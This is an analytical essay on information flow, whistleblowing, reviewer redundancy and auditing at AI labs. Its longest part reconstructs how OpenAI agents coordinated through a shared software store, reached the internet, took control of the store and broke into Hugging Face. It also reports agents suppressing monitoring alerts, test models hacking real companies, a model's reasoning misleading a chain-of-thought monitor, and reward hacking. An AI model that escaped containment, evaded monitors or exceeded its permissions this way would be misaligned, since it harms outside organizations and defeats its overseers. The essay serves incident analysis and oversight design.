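Suppose a company of 1,000 people could recognize a danger only by combining three findings, one each from training, testing and monitoring. If a separate random 30 percent of the staff can see each finding, about 27 people can see all three. If the company cuts access to 5 percent, the expected number falls to about 0.1, so probably nobody can. The cut reduces the number of people who could leak any one finding by a factor of six, but it reduces the expected number who could connect all three by a factor of 216.

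In real companies, access to information isn't random. Senior leaders can usually see everything but have the least time to read it. A company could get much of the benefit of openness by giving five people access to all three findings and time to compare them. This would add at most five potential leakers for each finding.

Outside assessors might do some of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors OpenAI engaged in November 2026 can see some of its model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to its researchers. METR will examine both alignment and monitoring for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI gives each assessor access based on what its evaluation requires, so information is compartmentalized among the assessors too.

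Barkett and colleagues attribute structural secrecy in AI laboratories to differences in information and incentives among safety teams, product teams and leaders. This is plausible, but their main evidence is that safety researchers resigned and accused their employers of putting products first. That doesn't show that leaders lacked information, since they may have heard the concerns and decided that the products mattered more.

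AI developers also face a problem that NASA did not, because the systems they monitor may be able to interfere with the monitoring. Automated monitoring depends on reporting by exception, since staff mostly look at an agent's activity after an alert. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An absence of alerts could then mean either that nothing was wrong or that the agent had blocked them.

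### Exit agreements and an uninformed board

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and not to reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never taken any back. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

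Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them. In its October 2024 policy, it promised not to impose terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Such a clause is deliberate secrecy, but it also worsens structural secrecy. A former engineer may know about only one odd result, and a journalist or regulator could learn more by comparing it with accounts from people on other teams. Nobody can make that comparison if all the former employees have promised to keep quiet. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, former employees told British MPs in 2026 that contracts and financial disincentives can still discourage staff from speaking.

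Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In a podcast interview the following May, she said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

These are different complaints. OpenAI's staff had regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview, so they may not have thought it worth reporting to the board, which would be structural secrecy. Giving directors inaccurate information, if Toner is right, would be worse. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety or security did not cause Altman's removal. That finding concerns the directors' motives and doesn't establish whether they had been properly informed.

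### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Information can also fail to reach people outside a company. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

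Government documents released in November show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline, which divides into three delays.

| Period, Australian time | Days | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | In OpenAI's records, before its security team documented the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | With OpenAI's security team |
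| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Moving through the Australian government |

The security team found the breach by August 12 at the latest, and possibly somewhat earlier. It was searching through billions of agent runs, so the first delay was a failure to detect the breach.

The second delay was deliberate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he admitted the response "was not good enough." He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide the breach permanently, but the system's owners had no chance to protect it in the meantime.

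Specialization helps explain why OpenAI wrote to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, collects security tips from the public. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. But a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system, and a security engineer might easily overlook that this was also a diplomatic and political matter.

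The email then ran into the same problem inside the government. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, rated the incident "low" impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until September 19. The "low" rating fairly described the damage to the portal, but it gave senior officials little reason to look at who had caused it.

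OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and it told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

In an October 12 letter, the parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review it had ordered. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) cautions that these ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but do not create a duty to report. The inquiry's final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarizes, calls for clear deadlines and for evaluators with "employee-like access," but its recommendations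 do not change the law either.

### Ways around the hierarchy

An employee whose manager does not pass on her warning needs another way to report it. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Neither company regularly publishes how many safety reports it receives or what it does about them.

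Employees can also go outside the company, with different legal protection in different places.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
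| New York, general labor law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A suspected breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| European Union, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Suspected breaches of the AI Act |

California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Its AI act gives no special protection to a product engineer who finds a problem outside her job, although the state's general labor law may cover her if she suspects a breach of the law. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that takes effect in January 2027, relies on the state's existing protections instead of adding its own. European law protects a broad range of people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a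 model can be dangerous without its developer breaching the Act.

There is little public record of how AI employees have used these protections. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and from 2027 California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of reports. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards.

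Whistleblowing helps most when one person knows enough to be alarmed. In her study of *Challenger*, Vaughan found that the engineers did speak up, but the relevant information never came together in one place. An employee who finds one puzzling log entry may have nothing that meets a legal definition of danger. She needs to be able to report it to someone who can compare it with what other people have found.

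Mandatory incident reports do only part of this. California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of such an incident requires actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably fall outside the definition unless the agent had deceived OpenAI in this way. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

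Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system has received about two million reports. It is more accurately described as confidential than as anonymous, the term Barkett and colleagues use, because NASA's analysts can contact the person for details before removing the name.

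In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works). They want developers to keep activity logs and other records and give them to investigators on request. An employee could then report a suspicion without having to take confidential records out of the company to prove it.

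Companies and employees will report less if they expect a report to be used against them. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that Australia's rapid review proposed a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The parliamentary inquiry would stop regulators from using the contents of certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but would still let them investigate independently.

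Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A report about a botched landing could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and only a dozen people may know about a strange result in one training run. Whoever ran the reporting system might have to hold a report until similar ones arrived from other companies, then warn all of them without saying where the problem first appeared. If the danger were urgent, that delay could be worse than exposing the person who reported it.

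## Why several reviewers can miss the same flaw

A company can add reviewers to catch flaws that one reviewer might miss. Suppose three people check an AI model before release, each catches 80 percent of its flaws, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. That chance is much higher if the reviewers relax their effort or share an assumption that leads them to miss the same flaw.

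| How the three reviewers work | Flaws that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independently, with full effort | 0.8% |
| Independently, but each catches only 50% because the others are checking | 12.5% |
| With full effort, but one flaw in five rests on an assumption they all share | About 21% |

If each reviewer's catch rate falls below about 41 percent, the three together miss more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

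Suppose three reviewers share an assumption that hides a fifth of a project's flaws from them, and each independently misses a fifth of the rest. Together they miss every flaw that rests on the assumption and 0.8 percent of the others, which is 20.6 percent of all flaws. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same assumption would reduce that only to 20.1 percent. Replacing one of the three with someone who doesn't share the assumption, and who misses a fifth of all flaws, would reduce it to under 5 percent.

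Comparing reviewers' results won't expose an assumption they share. Suppose two reviewers each find 40 flaws, and 32 of these are on both lists. If they miss flaws independently of each other, the model has about 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 flaws, so together they have missed only about two. But if the model had another dozen flaws that neither reviewer could recognize, their lists would not change, and neither would the estimate.

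Scott Sagan, a political scientist who had studied accidents with nuclear weapons, described these problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is about security at nuclear sites. He called relaxed effort "social shirking," which closely resembles what happens in the bystander experiments. A shared assumption leads to common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they have the same weakness. Sagan added that people who feel well protected may take bigger risks, and that an extra safeguard can itself cause an accident. Each additional guard at a nuclear site is also one more person who could help a thief.

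### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Many investors relied on a triple-A rating instead of examining the loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's rated about 30 mortgage securities triple-A every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those securities.

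The commission blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and resources, and a lack of public oversight. Payment gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, since a bank that disliked a rating could take its business elsewhere. But the agencies had charged bond issuers since the 1970s, and their ratings of ordinary corporate bonds had held up much better. Their models also gave too little weight to a steep nationwide fall in house prices, and a second opinion added little if it came from another agency that thought such a fall unlikely.

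Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, and that FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

In 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions at Boeing, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had counted on pilots to correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds, although many pilots did not know MCAS existed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of responding Boeing employees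 who did certification work reported undue pressure.

The sensor had no backup sensor, and the human backup depended on an assumption Boeing had reason to doubt. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, partly because information about the system had arrived in fragments. More FAA reviewers working from the same documents might well have missed the same danger.

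Barkett and colleagues see the same kind of self-certification in AI, where developers define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. AI developers have had more freedom than Boeing in one respect, because they did most of their early safety testing with no regulator to answer to, whereas the Boeing employees had a formal duty to represent the FAA.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Nurses often have to check each other's work before giving a drug. Douglass and colleagues tested this practice in 2018 with 43 pairs of nurses in a simulated emergency that contained two planted errors. Of the nurses who checked alone, 54 percent caught a wrong vial, compared with all of those who checked in pairs. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9 percent and 33 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

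Results from real wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses carried out a fully independent one for only 36. Usually the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the calculated dose. Among the doses that required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

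When double-checking was optional, however, the odds of an error were about 30 percent lower for the doses that nurses chose to double-check. This may be because a nurse who asks for a second opinion wants a real answer, while a compulsory check can become routine. The study doesn't establish that explanation, because it didn't randomly assign nurses to check alone or in pairs. A 2020 review of 13 studies found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors.

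### The Irregular evaluations

Irregular, a security company, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In some of its tests, the model's target was a fictional company on a network that the developers believed had no connection to the internet. But the network was connected, and in 2026 it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organizations' systems during these tests.

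The five companies explain the failure in different ways:

- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner." Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was wrong.
- OpenAI also described a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Its models, too, had instructions saying that they were in a simulation.
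- Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that appears in Anews' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). It learned of the breach from Irregular.
- Google pointed to a bug in the testing environment, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The breaches happened in May, and Google heard about them from Irregular in late July.
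- Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available." Irregular adds that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic.

All four developers assumed that the network was closed. Meta holds Irregular responsible for closing it, while Anthropic accepts that either side could have checked and is making its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." In these accounts, no company says who was supposed to confirm the isolation before a test began. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta what standards governed isolation and whether anyone had followed them. Irregular now plans to agree in writing with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

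Irregular puts the breaches at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after a model had taken hundreds of steps. Irregular typically had to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a breach. Testing the connection before the first run would have been a far better check, because it would have tested for the open network directly instead of for the rare breaches that resulted.

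Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about six months. The earliest known one dates from January 2026, but the company began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its first internal search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, according to a later Anthropic assessment. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

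Constantin argues that the breaches were largely one problem at one supplier, not four companies independently losing control of their models. Irregular likewise traces the issue to a single test scenario. A single scenario can't fully explain Anthropic's incidents, because the first three each involved a different one, although the same mistake about internet access could have affected all three.

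Sharing a contractor makes the companies' tests more likely to fail together, even if it doesn't necessarily make any one company's tests more likely to fail. It also removes a possible warning, since a developer with a different contractor might have noticed that its own tests were set up differently. But sharing also means Irregular could correct a common fault for all its customers at once, which is an advantage.

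An open network would have mattered less if the models had recognized real systems and left them alone. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google said its model stopped each time it realized it had entered a real service. Google did not consider this misalignment and had not thought the incidents needed to be disclosed publicly.

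Anthropic also played down misalignment at first, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure. It later concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. When it tested its monitoring software on the incidents, it found that one type of monitor would have missed the case it considered most worrying. That monitor read the model's written reasoning and accepted the repeated claim that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's own account does not check the model independently.

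### METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which had originally planned a two-day visit. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

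OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven questions. It did not cover earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report, but it agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general terms. METR could also say whether any important redaction remained unexplained, and it reported that none did.

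The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier described what a thorough investigation would require. METR's work at OpenAI fell short of that standard, but the terms it later agreed with Anthropic come closer.

| | METR's standard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
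| Evidence | Complete transcripts, plus tools to search training data | More than 1,000 transcripts | Transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents |
| Models | Ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model | Access to the relevant models under discussion in July |
| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |
| Remedies | Assess whether they address the cause | Excluded | Not specified |

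METR defends the arrangement partly because METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with sharing more data when the investigators pointed out gaps.

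Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling what it covered. Some thought the investigation was not fully independent because METR needed future access. The investigators also had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable." Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, so the investigators could have shared some of its blind spots.

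The report still contained findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company did not use its redaction rights to protect its reputation. But METR depends on access much as the rating agencies depend on fees, because a developer can withhold either from a reviewer it dislikes. METR's report also doesn't confirm OpenAI's own, since METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

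### Making outside audits more independent

A field experiment in India shows that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can greatly reduce false reports. In Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some plants under a different system. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, remeasured some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

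AI developers could adopt central payment fairly easily. Random assignment would be harder because few organizations can test the most capable models. Rechecking would also be harder because nobody can measure a model's safety as directly as a second auditor can measure smoke from the same chimney.

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI committed to in September 2026, work inside a company and can learn things a visitor would miss. But the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA were embedded too, and Boeing could influence their careers. People who work in a place for years may also adopt its assumptions, even if someone else pays them. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited how long the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate in the same way, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

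In the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, which has no legal force, six companies agreed to outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. If each company can choose, pay and replace its auditor, the accord will repeat an important weakness of the credit rating system. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. A legal requirement makes an audit harder to cancel, but the auditor's independence will still depend on who hires it and what it can see.

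Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. They describe four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers see how much an audit had covered. Six days at OpenAI is much closer to the lowest level than the highest. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

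Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding and access that don't depend on the developers. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings. A similar body for AI could examine remedies as well as causes, and a developer could not end the relationship after a critical report. It would still need experts from a small field, many of whom have worked at the companies they would investigate.

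Independent funding also doesn't stop reviewers from sharing assumptions. One remedy is to list the assumptions behind a test and assign a named person to check each one. Anthropic now sets requirements that contractors must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Developers could also plant harmless faults and count how many each reviewer finds. This would show whether reviewers had relaxed, and a fault that several of them missed might point to a shared assumption. However, developers can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

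## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

On three occasions before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff saw part of what the agents were doing, but each time the agents were soon able to continue. Most of the public evidence about the staff's decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

### Six weeks of signals

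The agents worked in closed environments and got their software from a shared store on OpenAI's research network. On May 12 an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Agents began finding such notes the next day, and they gradually came to use the store as a message board.

By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not identify the team or mention any action it took.

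On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff then advised against stopping the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Responders had worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way to move through the network.

The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had identified. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response.

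Agents reached the internet again early on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. When Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI finally caught the agents through a separate attack on its own infrastructure. Its security tool raised an alert on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies compared their findings.

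| Signal | Who saw it | What they did | Who did not know | Likely cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: messages and forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | Not disclosed | Incident leaders, who were still unaware of the message board in July | An interrupted training run |
| June 27: network alert | Security responders and on-call staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised against stopping | Incident leaders | A delayed test |
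| July 5: outage and compromised store | Incident responders and leaders | Rebuilt the store and resumed tests two days later | The leaders did not know about the message board | A longer gap in cyber tests |
| July 19: attack on OpenAI's systems | Security responders | Began stopping ExploitGym the same day | Nobody had yet made the link to Hugging Face | A delayed test |

The costs in the last column are inferences, because OpenAI gives no figures. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so pausing its evaluation would not have delayed its launch. Stopping a training run in May would probably have cost more, but the team might have been able to repair the store without stopping the run.

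In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. By a rough calculation, a two-day stop on June 27 at the same daily cost would have been worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-seven chance of preventing that pause, even ignoring the harm to Hugging Face. Interrupting one test almost certainly costs less per day than interrupting training, so the break-even chance was probably lower. The on-call staff could not have made this calculation at the time, but they could have known that a short stop would cost little without foreseeing the break-in.

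Continuing also made the agents more dangerous. OpenAI trained the research prototype while the message board and internet access were available. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and that this behavior became more common during one of the prototype's training runs. If the team had closed the store's internet route in May, the prototype might have been less likely to look for a way out in July.

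A longer stop might also have given staff time to examine the test itself. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the company as saying they "should" have. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. An earlier response might not have prevented the break-in, because agents got around the repairs of July 5 and 6 within about a day of the restart.

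### Four explanations

OpenAI's technical report contains no interviews with the staff involved and none of their messages. There is little evidence of what they were thinking, so explanations of their decisions have to rely mostly on what they did.

**Ordinary misdiagnosis** fits the June decision well. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. In a hacking test, an agent probing the network can suggest that the test is working. A responder who thought so would have misjudged something new, without necessarily lowering any standard.

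But the responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing. They misjudged how much it mattered. By July 5 the problem was also more familiar, since security teams routinely deal with compromised servers. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, argues that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the store but failed to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence." Williams had the benefit of hindsight, but watching a system closely after an attack is ordinary security practice. OpenAI lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store, but does not say whether anyone noticed them before the evaluations resumed.

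**Failure to share information** is the best-documented explanation for the July restart. Responders had known about the message board since June 27, but the leaders handling the outage eight days later did not. If they had, they might have asked why so many agents were using the same trick and whether closing a few routes would be enough.

This looks like structural secrecy, but OpenAI's phrase "not apparent" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody told the leaders, or that the information was in an incident log and they did not see its importance. The log and any handover notes would show which is true. Poor communication also cannot explain why the people who knew about the message board in May and June let the agents continue.

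The evidence for **unclear ownership** is less direct. The on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which suggests that someone else could have made the decision, but OpenAI does not identify that person. The company acknowledges that agents' behavior may not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer might therefore leave a misbehaving model to the researchers, while the researchers assume that security has cleared it.

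That would be diffusion of responsibility only if both groups thought there was a danger, and there is no public evidence that they did. The events of July 19 also count against this explanation, because responders evidently could stop the test when they were worried enough. After an alert from the company's security monitoring about the same evaluation, they began stopping it that day, before OpenAI had clarified who had the authority to make decisions.

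**A normalized anomaly** would mean staff had come to accept agents' escapes because earlier ones had done no visible harm. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by an unintended shortcut, as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to patch. Staff used to patching such shortcuts could easily have seen the message board as another one. They repaired the store and resumed the tests two days later, which fits that habit.

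No public evidence shows that the June responders knew what the other team had seen in May. The leaders who approved or allowed the July restart had never heard of the message board, so they cannot have grown used to it. Normalization is more plausible among researchers who watched agents every day. To test this, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed before June 27, and what reasons they gave.

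No single explanation covers all the decisions. Misdiagnosis is the most likely explanation for June 27, and the failure to pass on information is the most likely one for the July 7 restart. The late-May observation is the hardest to explain because OpenAI has disclosed so little about it.

California's Attorney General suggests something closer to amoral calculation. The state's lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards because its culture put growth and rapid development first. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape. Ignoring a warning and missing it are different failures, since people can ignore a warning only if they have recognized it. In OpenAI's account, people saw signs but underestimated them, which falls somewhere between ignoring and missing them.

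The state's argument is stronger when applied to decisions OpenAI made before the agents escaped. The company already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research like the ExploitGym tests. That was a choice about where to put safeguards, not the result of someone misreading an alert. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

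### What OpenAI promised to change

In August, OpenAI set out a new procedure for incidents in which models misbehave. Its main parts address different failures, and some would have made little difference on June 27.

| Promised change | Failure it addresses | Likely effect on June 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers: a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, with a required response for each | Misdiagnosis and normalized anomalies | Large, because the list is to include unauthorized coordination between agents |
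| Named response teams, drawn from security, safety and other functions | Information that does not travel | Moderate, if a safety researcher had recognized what the messages meant |
| Decision rights for pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart | Unclear ownership | Small, unless the owner had been more worried than the on-call staff |
| Automatic stopping of evaluations when nobody answers an alert | Diffusion of responsibility | None, because staff did answer |

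Severity triggers are the most promising of these changes. A responder who sees agents coordinating without permission would have to report it even if she thought it was harmless, so a mistaken diagnosis would no longer be enough to keep the test running. She would also have to report it even if she had seen the behavior ten times before. But OpenAI can list only the kinds of behavior it has thought of, and people could start to interpret the severity levels more leniently as reports accumulate.

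The right to approve a restart would have mattered more on July 7, because a named person would have had to decide whether the repaired store was safe. That person could have asked to see the June alert first. Without the information from June, they might still have approved the restart.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had installed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is better than finding out afterwards. But the people who saw the earlier signals had much longer to act: about 46 days from May 26, 14 from June 27 and six from July 5. Earlier detection would therefore help only if staff also responded differently.

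OpenAI was also building tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company. Making evaluations easier to stop should encourage people to stop them, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. Several of these changes were unfinished when OpenAI described them, including the severity triggers and the system for automatic stopping.

### The pauses in August and September

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the workloads it knew were using the research prototype's family of models. It found and stopped one more on July 29. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the wider two-week training pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some model work was still paused on August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on August 28.

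The Press Trust of India reported that about three weeks later, on September 20, an agent in a training run again escaped its restrictions, getting past an internet filter and querying an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for restarting, but said it first wanted to be confident that it had additional safeguards.

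Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Guardian, describes the pause as part of a more cautious approach by OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did act more cautiously in September, when it stopped a training run after a single agent escaped, than in June, when on-call staff let a test continue although they knew agents were using it to move through the network. If people at OpenAI had come to see escapes as normal, the break-in seems to have changed their minds, at least for a while.

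OpenAI's barriers failed again, even though its staff were now looking for escapes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, the safety-report lead who resigned soon afterwards, argued that OpenAI makes further failures inevitable by fixing safety problems only as they emerge. He also cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" had failed to stop an agent. If so, giving someone clear authority to stop the agent would not have been enough, because that person would also have needed a working switch.

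Robinson's criticism fits the repairs of July 5 and 6 well. Responders closed the routes they had found, but the agents that had been looking for routes were soon running again. Robinson recommended borrowing from nuclear power and aviation, which use several layers of protection and slow, careful planning to keep one mistake from causing a disaster.

### What later inquiries have added

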